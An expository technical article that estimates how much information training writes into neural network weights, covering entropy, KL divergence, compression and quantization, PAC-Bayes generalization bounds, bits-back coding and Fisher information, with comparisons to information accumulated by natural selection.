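# How many bits of information training writes into neural network weights, and how the total compares with evolution

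## What it means to count the bits in a set of weights

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Engineers start the weights at random values, then run a training procedure that adjusts them using a large body of text. The finished list fills a file of definite size, but that size can differ enormously from the amount of information training put there. Biologists face the same problem with genomes, where natural selection takes the place of training and much of the sequence may be there by chance.

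A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave the token that actually comes next, so a lower probability means a higher loss. A token with probability 1/8 has a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The training procedure uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each weight would lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step that way. If the step raises the token's probability from 1/8 to 1/4, the loss falls from 3 bits to 2. Training repeats this with new batches of text for hundreds of thousands of steps. The finished model contains only the final values of the weights, with no record of why they changed.

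### Bits, codes and programs

A bit on a disk is a binary digit, a 0 or a 1, but in information theory a bit is an amount of information. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, compares confusing the two to mistaking a pint bottle for a pint of milk, because a binary digit can convey up to one bit but often conveys less. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a traveller who meets three forks in a row needs 3 bits to reach one of eight destinations. More generally, an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits.

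Entropy is the average of that quantity over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. Stone's other coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, so heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32, for an entropy of 0.469 bits per flip.

A code is a scheme for turning outcomes into binary digits and back, and the code length of an object is the number of digits the scheme uses for it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that a good code can bring the average number of digits per flip down to just over the entropy, but no lower. A thousand flips of the 90/10 coin therefore fit into about 470 digits. Writing one digit per flip, without using the bias, also describes the flips correctly but takes 1,000 digits. Any code length is therefore an upper limit on the number of digits needed, because a shorter code may exist.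 Codes and probabilities are also interchangeable, since a code that uses L digits for an outcome is the right one when that outcome has probability 2⁻ᴸ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the price of using the wrong code. If outcomes follow a distribution Q and the code suits a distribution P, the expected extra cost is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Coding the 90/10 coin as if it were fair takes 1 bit per flip, when the best code would average 0.469, so the divergence is 0.531 bits. Swapping the two coins changes the divergence to 0.737 bits, the excess per flip from coding a fair coin with the 90/10 code.

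Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports the result. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so it conveys 0.531 bits. This equals the divergence just computed because the report moves a listener from even odds to 90/10 odds, and mutual information is the average KL divergence of the listener's beliefs after the report from their beliefs before it.

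All of these quantities describe probability distributions. Kolmogorov complexity instead applies to a single object, such as a finished network. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the object and stops. A million zeros have a complexity of a few hundred bits at most, because a program of about thirty characters can print them. A million fair coin flips almost always need close to a million bits, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so every practical figure is the length of a particular code that someone has constructed.

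### Why the file size is not the answer

A network of a billion weights, stored at 16 digits each, fills a file of 16 billion digits. Before training begins, a random number generator sets the weights. It follows a fixed recipe that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of values. The generator in JAX, a widely used machine learning library, does this by encrypting the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026). Anyone with the same library can rebuild all billion weights from the seed and a line or two giving the network's shape and the scale of the random values, which together take a few hundred bits.

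No compression tool would discover this from the file, because the weights cannot be distinguished from noise by any statistical test that a computer could run in reasonable time, and nobody can read the seed back out of them. So a set of weights can have a very short description that nobody could discover from the weights alone, and a measured code length can be far above the true minimum without any sign that it is.

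Suppose this network is then trained on ten short sentences of twenty tokens each. Almost every weight may change, but the seed, the training recipe and the ten sentences are enough to describe the result. The receiver can rerun the training and get the same billion weights, provided the arithmetic is exactly reproducible. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes at most 15 bits, so the sentences add about 3,000 bits to the description. If the examples were instead ten pictures that the receiver already had, and only their labels were new, each a digit from 0 to 9, the labels would add about 33 bits.

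*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind to argue against methods that try to measure the information from the finished weights alone. A network with billions of parameters that has seen only a few data points must be highly compressible, but its weights show none of the usual signs. Few of them are zero, the tables they form do not reduce to smaller tables, and quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) can remove only a limited number of bits before the outputs change. The paper also concludes that the number of bits needed to write down the weights directly can greatly exceed the information they hold, especially when the model is large and there is little data.

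The rerun argument limits the information in any trained network's weights to the bits needed to specify the seed, the training recipe and the data. If the data is only ten sentences, this limit is tiny, so the weights must hold very little information. The limit is much less useful for a trillion tokens, because the text itself is huge and much of its detail may leave no lasting trace in the weights.

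### Every count needs a reference

A weight treated as an exact real number has infinitely many decimal places, and Stone points out that the entropy of any such continuous quantity is, strictly, infinite. Quantities that compare two states of uncertainty, such as mutual information, avoid this problem. We can therefore ask how far training narrowed a weight down from a prior assumption about its value, called the reference distribution.

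Suppose a weight is equally likely to start anywhere between −1 and 1, and after training the network works equally well as long as the weight stays inside some interval of width 1/8. Training has cut the range by a factor of 16, which is 4 bits. If the starting range had been −4 to 4, the factor would be 64 and the count 6 bits, even though the trained network is the same.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks*, measured the information in a model relative to the network it started from. They compared two code lengths for the labels of a fixed set of fresh pictures, one with the coding started from the initial network and one with it started from the trained network, and took the reduction as the information that training added. Starting from random weights, a network that learned ten Japanese characters gained significantly more than one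 that learned ten handwritten digits. The gain from the Japanese characters was smaller when the starting network could already classify digits, presumably because the two tasks share stroke patterns. Training the digit classifier on the same digits with their labels swapped around added very little.

Kolmogorov complexity is also measured relative to a reference, the programming language, though this is less obvious. Switching languages changes the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits that depends only on the two languages. One can usually ignore this difference for an object of billions of bits, but it can outweigh everything else for an object of ten bits.

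For evolution, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information as the KL divergence of the distribution of genotypes that arise under selection from the distribution the same population would reach through mutation and chance alone. DNA has four letters, so selection adds 2n bits if it fixes the letters at n sites. The letters at the remaining sites add no bits, because a rerun of evolution under identical conditions would probably leave different ones there. By this definition, the human genome likely holds far less than its maximum of about 6 billion bits.

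A related idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he proposes to rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take the logarithm. Hitting a target that chance would hit one time in a million then counts as about 20 bits. The scheme requires a ranking and a measure over outcomes, and the choice of measure is disputed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows this measure, the default distribution, to be either what one expects if nobody acts or what one expects from some default action. For a language model, the default could be the untrained network. If the model gets further training, the network as it stood before that training is an equally defensible default. These choices can give very different bit counts.

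### Stored, selected and transmitted information

"Information" can refer to three different quantities here. Stored information is what the weights or the genome hold at a given moment. Selected information is how improbable the outcome of training or selection would be under the reference distribution. Transmitted information is what passes through a channel, for instance from data to weights or from parents to offspring.

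Suppose a very large population has a gene with three sites, each either 0 or 1, and the eight variants are equally common. The climate turns cold or hot with even odds. Cold kills every carrier of a 0 at the first site, and heat kills every carrier of a 1 there. If it turns cold, half of the variants survive. A random draw from the original population had a 1/2 chance of being a survivor, so the selected information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Yudkowsky counts selection the same way in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he says that the gene pool gains at most 1 bit if half the children die. (The post also estimates a ceiling on useful DNA, which his own simulation did not support.) Stored information is the divergence between the survivors' distribution, over four variants, and the original distribution, over eight. That is also 1 bit, although the gene could store 3.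 The climate also transmits 1 bit to the gene pool, because the first site of any survivor shows whether the climate turned cold or hot.

The corresponding classifier has three weights, each either on or off, and starts in one of the eight possible settings at random. Its trainer shows it one picture, which is equally likely to be labeled cat or dog. The first weight alone determines the output for this picture, and training sets that weight so the output matches the label. Half of the eight settings would already have given the right output, so the selected information is 1 bit. For either label, training narrows the possible settings from eight to four, so the trained network stores 1 bit. The label had 1 bit of entropy and can now be read from the first weight, so 1 bit went from the data to the weights.

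The agreement is fragile. Slight changes to either story pull the numbers apart:

| Case | Selected (bits) | Stored (bits) | Transmitted (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cull, climate uncertain beforehand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cull, climate certain to turn cold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten culls in the same climate, with 10 percent copying errors between them | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| One label sets one weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
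| One label sets two weights alike | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Five coin-flip labels for one picture, each overwriting the last | 5 | 1 | 5 |

When the climate is certain to turn cold, the same variants die and the gene pool changes just as much, but its mutual information with the climate is zero because the survivors provide no new information about the climate. This is a practical problem for language models, since there is usually one training set and one trained network. For this reason, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, switch from mutual information to a Kolmogorov version, which measures how much shorter the description of the data becomes when the trained model is available.

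In the ten culls, copying errors flip the first site in a tenth of each new generation, and the next cull removes that tenth. Each repair adds log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits, to the selected total, but the first site still holds only one bit. The selected total can therefore grow large over many generations while the genome gains little information. Hledík and colleagues prove that, in general, the information a population gains over a period is at most the sum of the amounts of selection in each generation, where each amount is again a KL divergence.

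When two weights move together, the selected count is 2 bits and the transmitted count is 1. The label supplied one bit, and the other came from the training rule, which would have set the weights alike whatever the label was. The same thing happens on a much larger scale in real training, where a single example can shift a billion weights at once. If we take the rule as given, the label is enough to describe the result, so the stored information is 1 bit. If we score only the network's output on the picture and ignore its weights, the selected information is also 1 bit. The reference therefore includes both what we treat as known and what we treat as the outcome.

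The overwritten labels show the reverse, that a network can receive more bits than it keeps. Five bits pass into the network one after another, but the first weight has room for only one, so the other four are lost. Morris and colleagues state the corresponding limit for real networks, which is that the information memorized about a data set cannot exceed the entropy of the trained weights. The bit that remains is also useless, because a label chosen by coin flip doesn't help predict the label of the next picture. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier measures of model information for counting memorized noise together with patterns that carry over to new data.

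### An example model

Figures per weight or per token mean more when they refer to one definite network. A convenient one has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the size of Chinchilla, a language model from the company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 smaller models to learn how to divide a fixed computing budget between more parameters and more text, and then built Chinchilla as a test of the answer. Its attraction here is that they published the constants of their scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and data. For N parameters and D tokens the loss in nats per token is

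$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of the text itself, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so applying the formula at 70 billion is a moderate extrapolation.

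Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than current models generally are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is the best choice only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer costs less to run afterwards, and developers have moved toward such models. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has a version with the same 70 billion parameters as Chinchilla and about 15 trillion training tokens, more than ten times Chinchilla's ratio. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues cite was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A count of bits per weight or per token for Chinchilla may therefore not apply to current models.

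A network with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has a raw size of 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. The size depends on the number format. Hoffmann and colleagues did the main computations with 16-bit numbers but kept a 32-bit copy of the weights during training, and that copy takes up 2.24 trillion bits for the same network.

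## Compressing the finished weights, and what generalization bounds prove

A network stored at 16 bits per weight can usually be compressed. If an engineer rounds every weight to one of 16 values and the network still does its job, then 4 bits per weight are enough to describe a network that does that job. This code length is an upper limit on the information in the rounded network's weights. The rounded network differs slightly from the trained one, and the difference matters more as the compression gets harsher.

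### Rounding weights and deleting them

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest entry in a short list of allowed values. A plain code for K values spends log₂ K bits on each weight. Some values are usually much more common than others, though, and a code that gives the common ones shorter labels does better. Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, write the total for n weights as

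$$n\,H(\mu) + K\log_2 n + K b,$$

where H(μ) is the entropy of the frequencies with which the K values occur in the network. The other two terms pay for sending the frequencies and the values themselves, at b bits per value. They hardly count when millions of weights share a handful of values.

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero, and the same formula covers it because zero becomes a very common value. Suppose 90 percent of the weights are zero and the rest are spread evenly over 15 other values. Marking which weights are zero takes 0.469 bits per weight, the entropy of a 90/10 coin, and specifying the values of the others adds 0.1 × log₂ 15 = 0.391 bits. The total is 0.86 bits per weight, compared with 4 for the plain code. Wiedemann and colleagues compressed an image classifier 71-fold by making the entropy part of what training minimizes.

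Language models seem to tolerate less compression. *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (2026) describes compressing a Polish model with 11 billion parameters from 22 gigabytes to 3.26, about 2.4 bits per weight. Four unrelated methods, using between 2.4 and 3.58 bits per weight, all scored between 78.1 and 79.4 percent on multiple-choice questions, which the paper takes as a hint of an information-theoretic limit for this model. That inference is weak, because such a limit should allow higher scores as the number of bits rises, and the scores barely changed. Two further methods preserved the multiple-choice scores, but the model wrote incoherent text because a processing step was missing when it ran.

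Models get clearly worse at around 2 bits per weight. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), 2-bit versions of two Qwen3 models gave worse answers and reasoned in a less orderly way. *pQuant* (2026) reports that models below 2 bits per weight have less than 80 percent of the capability of their 16-bit counterparts, though it offers a training method that narrows the gap.

### Training in a random subspace

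Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, limit what training can change in the first place. They generate the D starting weights θ₀ from one random seed, and a fixed table P with D rows and d columns from another. Training then adjusts only a list w of d numbers, and the weights follow from

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P w.$$

Every weight can still change, but only together with the others, along d random directions. A receiver can rebuild the network from the two seeds and the d numbers, so the random starting values add almost nothing to the length of this code.

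Li and colleagues give the example of a puzzle with 1,000 weights in which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. These ten requirements leave a 990-dimensional region of solutions, which a random 10-dimensional slice through the 1,000-dimensional space almost surely meets. They define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions at which such slices contain solutions, which is 10 here.

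They then trained a network of 199,210 weights on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. About 750 directions were enough to reach 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary training. At 32 bits each, 750 numbers take 24,000 bits, about 260 times fewer than the full set of weights takes. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so almost all the added weights were redundant for this task.

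The measured dimension depends heavily on the 90 percent threshold. When Li and colleagues required the full accuracy of ordinary training instead, the dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. It proves that under this strict definition any bounded set has the largest possible dimension, that of the whole weight space. A useful definition therefore needs some tolerance, either in what counts as a solution or in how often the plane has to meet one.

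### From a short code to a guarantee

A short code also limits how high the network's error rate is likely to be on data it has never seen, and many of the shortest codes on record come from researchers who wanted such limits. The derivation starts with a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the data. The model is tested on n independent examples and gets each one right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error rate R exceeds its observed error rate R̂ by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

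Training breaks the assumption, because it picks the model after seeing the examples, and among enough candidates some will look good by luck. The remedy is to make the inequality hold for all candidates at once. Suppose a code, also fixed in advance, describes model h in ℓ(h) bits and lets the receiver tell where each description ends. For any such code, the values 2^(−ℓ(h)) add up to at most 1 over all models. So we can allow model h a failure probability of δ·2^(−ℓ(h)), and the chance that the inequality fails for any model at all is then at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to that allowance and solving for ε gives the finite-hypothesis bound, which holds for every model at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

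$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the 24,000-bit digit classifier gets 10 percent of 60,000 training pictures wrong and δ = 0.05, the square root is √((16,636 + 3)/120,000), or about 0.37. We can then be 95 percent confident that the error on new digits is at most 47 percent. The true error is probably close to 10 percent, but the bound is still well below the 90 percent error rate of guessing among ten digits. Coding all 199,210 weights at 32 bits each would have raised the square root to about 6 and the bound to about 600 percent. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is no lower than the error rate of guessing.

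The PAC-Bayes form replaces the single model with a distribution Q over models that all perform well, and the code with a prior P that nobody may adjust to the data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, explain why this costs fewer bits. Naming one particular draw from Q takes, on average, the cross-entropy H(Q, P), the expected code length under P. But any draw would do, so the sender can let the choice among them carry a second message and get H(Q) bits back. What remains is the KL divergence, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

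$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\hat R] + \sqrt{\frac{D(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}},$$

with the divergence in nats. If Q is a single model to which P gives probability 2^(−ℓ), the divergence is ℓ ln 2 and the two bounds nearly coincide.

### Bounds for image classifiers

According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Langford and Caruana applied this theory to shallow networks in 2002, but nobody had a nonvacuous bound for a deep network until 2017. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy obtained one on an easier version of MNIST, in which the network only has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They searched for a broad distribution of weight settings around the trained network that still classified well. For a network of 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats,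 or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights. The bound on the error was 16.1 percent, and the true error was about 3 percent.

They also trained a network of the same shape on 55,000 labels chosen by coin flip. The divergence rose to 201,131 nats, about 290,000 bits, and the bound became vacuous, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. But 55,000 coin flips contain only 55,000 bits. By the rerun argument, the network holds little more than that for anyone who already has the pictures. The divergence therefore overstates the information in the network at least fivefold, which no one could tell from the divergence alone.

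Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard compression tools. They deleted all but 1.5 percent of the 431,000 weights in LeNet-5, a digit classifier, and rounded the rest to 16 values. The compressed network took up 8.1 KiB, of which about 3 KiB stored the values and most of the rest recorded which weights were kept. Because the network tolerates some noise, the bound could count its size as only 6.23 KiB, or 51,000 bits, which limited the error rate to 46 percent. For ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, they compressed a larger network to 350 KiB and got a bound of 96.5 percent, where guessing would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

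Lotfi and colleagues combined subspace training with quantization and compressed LeNet-5 to 0.38 KB, about 3,000 bits, with an upper bound on test error of 11.6 percent. Their ImageNet network compressed to 46.3 KB, with a bound of about 94 percent. For one design of digit classifier, the upper limit on information in the weights fell from 51,000 bits to 3,000 in four years. This drop reflects better compression, since it is hard to believe that the later networks had learned seventeen times less. Lotfi and colleagues think their own compression is unlikely to be close to the theoretical limit.

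Their bounds also depended heavily on the prior. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the bound was 58.2 percent when they coded the network relative to random starting weights, and 35.1 percent when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet. It fell to 16.6 percent when they trained the starting network on part of the CIFAR-10 data itself. The KL divergence was then close to zero, because nearly all the learning had already gone into the prior. A tiny divergence from a trained starting point is therefore a poor measure of the total information that training wrote into the weights.

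### Bounds for language models

These bounds are hard to apply to text because the tokens in a document are not independent examples and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) counted each document as one example. They also capped the loss on each token at log₂(V/α) bits by mixing the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing over the V tokens in the vocabulary.

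They applied this to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. To make the code short enough, they trained the model from scratch in a subspace, and the bound came to 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for guessing. But the compressed model had learned far less than the ordinary one. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, which is vacuous.

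Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, got around this by counting every token as an example. Their method allows for dependence between tokens, but its guarantee is narrower. It covers the loss on newly drawn next tokens after contexts in the training text, but not the loss on new contexts. Because the bound divides the code length by the number of examples, now over a trillion, the code could be much longer, and ordinary quantization compressed the weights enough. The bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, at 2 bits per weight, were 4.28 bits per token for 7 billion weights, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

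The largest model predicts text best but has the worst bound. Its code is about ten times as long as the smallest model's because it has ten times as many weights, and this makes the square-root term about three times larger. The 70-billion-parameter model may well have learned more than the smaller ones, but its code would be just as long if it had not.

### The bound of Finzi and colleagues

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and applied it to models trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight. The central quantity is the code length per training token, in nats. For N weights at b bits each and D tokens, it is

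$$C = \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

plus a negligible term for the confidence level. Write R̂ for the training loss of the original model and R̂_q for that of its quantized version. The expected loss of the quantized and smoothed model is then at most

$$\hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + (\hat R_q - \hat R),$$

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around what the model itself would expect. The main gain is in the term C ln V. In the earlier token-level bound, the corresponding term grew with the square root of C, which is larger than C whenever C is below 1.

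Their sample calculation uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (so ln V is about 11), 3 bits per weight, and one weight per 20 tokens. C is then 3 × 0.693/20, which they round to 1/9.

| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Length of the code, weighted by the loss of a random guess | 1.22 |
| Σ√C, with Σ about 1/10 | Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing the predictions | 0.47 |
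| R̂_q − R̂ | Damage done by quantization | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

Such a model has a training loss of around 2 nats per token, so the bound limits its expected loss on new text to nearly 4 nats, well below the 11 nats of a random guess.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and whose developers released the training data and snapshots from during training. They chose the snapshots at about 20 tokens per weight, quantized them to 4 bits and measured each term. They left out the 12-billion model because it did not quantize properly. Across the others, both the variation term and the damage from quantization shrank as the models grew. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), stayed constant because they depend only on the bits per weight and the ratio of weights to tokens, which were both fixed. The bound still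 improved with size, mainly because larger models have a lower training loss.

This is substantial evidence about generalization, since it covers models that did not have to be weakened first, but it adds little as a measurement of information, because the figure of 4 bits per weight is a quantizer setting. An untrained network with the same number of weights would have the same C, and only its loss would differ. Finzi and colleagues are aware of this problem and also use the course of training to derive a limit that grows more slowly than the number of weights.

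### How far the inference reaches

At 4 bits per weight, the example model with 70 billion parameters takes 280 billion bits, or 35 gigabytes. That is a quarter of its 16-bit size, and 0.2 bits for each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens. If rounding to 4 bits does not seriously degrade the model, 280 billion bits is a valid upper limit on the information in a network that performs about as well. With C at 0.139, the bound of Finzi and colleagues would add about 2.1 nats per token to the training loss, not counting the increase in loss from quantization.

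It would also take 280 billion bits to describe the untrained network, or the Llama 3 model of the same size, which was trained on far more text. A code that writes out every weight records the random starting values along with whatever training added, so its length grows with the size of the network, however little the network has learned. Subspace codes avoid most of this extra length, but so far they have done so for language models only by making the models much worse.

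Good performance on new data does not show that a short code exists, either. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a bound for a compressed network need not carry over to the original, so they bound the original directly. They divide the space of possible inputs into regions and count the training examples in each, without compressing the network or estimating how many bits it holds. The method gave nonvacuous bounds for all 30 of the ImageNet classifiers they tried, which had up to 600 million weights. For one large network with an error of 20 percent on held-out pictures, the bound was 30 percent, far tighter than the 94 percent that compression had given on ImageNet.

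Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower limit, based on overfitting. If a classifier makes fewer mistakes on its training examples than on new ones, its mistakes help reveal which examples it was trained on, so it must store some information about them. The entropy of the trained classifier, taken over random training sets, is therefore at least the number of examples times a quantity that depends on the two error rates. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying fractions of the labels randomized, then pruned them. Removing half the weights caused essentially no loss of training accuracy in any network, even when all the labels were random. Under heavier pruning, performance fell faster in networks trained with more of the labels randomized. The argument gives no useful minimum for a network that does equally well on training and new examples, although such a network may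 have learned a great deal.

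## How much noise the weights tolerate

Writing every weight at the same precision uses as many bits for a weight that does nothing as for one the network depends on. Adding noise to a weight shows how much precision it needs. If a small random change to the weight leaves the predictions unchanged, the weight does not need to be recorded more precisely than the size of that change. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise therefore needs few bits, and one that could take any plausible value without changing the predictions needs none.

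### The cost of one weight

Suppose the receiver expects a weight to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation s. This is the reference. Training arrives at the value w, and the network still works when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs it. The cost is the KL divergence of the noisy weight from the reference, which in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{s}{\sigma}+\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{w^2+\sigma^2}{s^2}-1\right).$$

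The first term depends on the ratio of the two widths. The second adds bits for values far from the centre and subtracts bits for values near it, and it averages to zero over many weights if s matches their actual spread. The average number of bits per weight is then log₂(s/σ).

With a reference width of s = 0.1 and a noise width of σ = 0.01, a weight at 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, or about log₂ 10. A weight at zero takes 2.6 bits and one at 0.3 takes 9.1. Doubling the noise width reduces each figure by about one bit. A weight at zero takes zero bits if the noise is as wide as the reference.

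The noise has to disturb all the weights at once, because testing them one at a time would overestimate how much noise they tolerate. Near a minimum, the loss grows with the square of the disturbance, and the increases from independent disturbances add up. If noise in one weight does a barely acceptable amount of damage, the same noise in all 70 billion weights of the example model does 70 billion times as much. To undo that, each noise width must shrink by a factor of about 265,000, which adds 18 bits per weight.

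### Getting the random bits back

As with PAC-Bayes bounds, the number of bits is this low only because the sender can use the choice of one exact value to encode a second message. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) used this to send noisy weights, in a scheme now called bits-back coding. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the idea to work by Wallace in 1990.

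The sender and receiver share the inputs, the network design and the learning algorithm, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains the network and gets a noise distribution for each weight. The sender then uses a string of random bits to pick one value from that distribution, to within, say, a millionth. For the weight at 0.1, coding this value under the reference takes 18.7 bits on average. The sender also transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right ones.

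The receiver now has the correct outputs, so he can run the same learning algorithm and recover the same noise distribution. From that distribution and the value the sender picked, he can work out which random bits the sender used to pick it, 15.3 on average. Subtracting these from the bits needed to send the value leaves a net 3.3 bits. A finer tolerance would increase the bits sent and the bits recovered equally.

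Hinton and van Camp tried this on a network with 521 weights, trained on only 105 examples to predict how effective certain peptide molecules were. With no limit on the information in the weights, its squared error on new molecules was 0.967 times the error from always guessing the average. Training that minimized the total description length reduced the ratio to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 they got from a conventional penalty on large weights.

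They had to increase the penalty on information in the weights gradually, though. With the full penalty from the start, training quickly settled on weights that held almost no information, and the network predicted the average for every molecule. This useless solution had the shortest total description, which they called a "serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. With 105 examples, an error of 0.286 saves only about 95 bits in coding the outputs, so the useful network would have the shorter total description only if all 521 weights could be described in fewer bits than that. The useful network had clearly learned something, and the code may have used too many bits to describe its weights. The code treats the noise in each weight as independent, which overstates the information when weights can vary together.

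### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if the weights can move a good distance without raising the loss much. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched for flat minima by looking for large boxes in weight space in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of their 1997 article *Flat Minima*. Each box is centred on a set of weights and has one edge per weight. The edges are as long as possible while every point in the box keeps the error below a fixed tolerance. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, and training minimizes the error and this number together.

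In one test, the network classified points as left or right of a line, and some of the training labels were wrong. Ordinary training kept adjusting the weights to fit the wrong labels. The search for flat minima left one working hidden unit and disconnected the input for the vertical coordinate, which was irrelevant.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber list as an advantage that their method needs no reference distribution chosen in advance. Without one, the method can compare networks of the same shape, but the total number of bits is undefined, because the bits per weight depend on the range of values the weight could have taken.

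### Fisher and Shannon information in the weights

How much damage counts as harmless is a separate choice. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, express it as an exchange rate β, the number of nats of training loss worth accepting to save one nat in the weights. They look for the noise distribution Q that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training loss}]+\beta\,D(Q\,\|\,P),$$

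and define the information in the weights as the divergence D(Q‖P) at that minimum.

The best amount of noise for a weight depends on its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight. The Fisher information is the squared derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over inputs and over outputs sampled from the network's own predictions rather than the true labels. If the network gets nearly all its training examples right, the Fisher information is close to the curvature of the loss.

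For a single weight with Fisher information F, added up over the training set, the best noise has variance β/(F + β/s²). With β = 1 and s = 0.1, a weight with F = 9,900 gets noise of width 0.01, as in the earlier example. A weight with F = 0 gets noise as wide as the reference. For the whole network, F becomes a matrix and the width term of the cost becomes

$$\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\left(I+\frac{s^2}{\beta}F\right).$$

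The determinant multiplies the sensitivities along independent directions in the space of weights, so its logarithm adds up their contributions to the number of bits. A direction can combine several weights, so the determinant also accounts for weights whose changes cancel out. Quadrupling the sensitivity along a direction that already matters adds about one bit.

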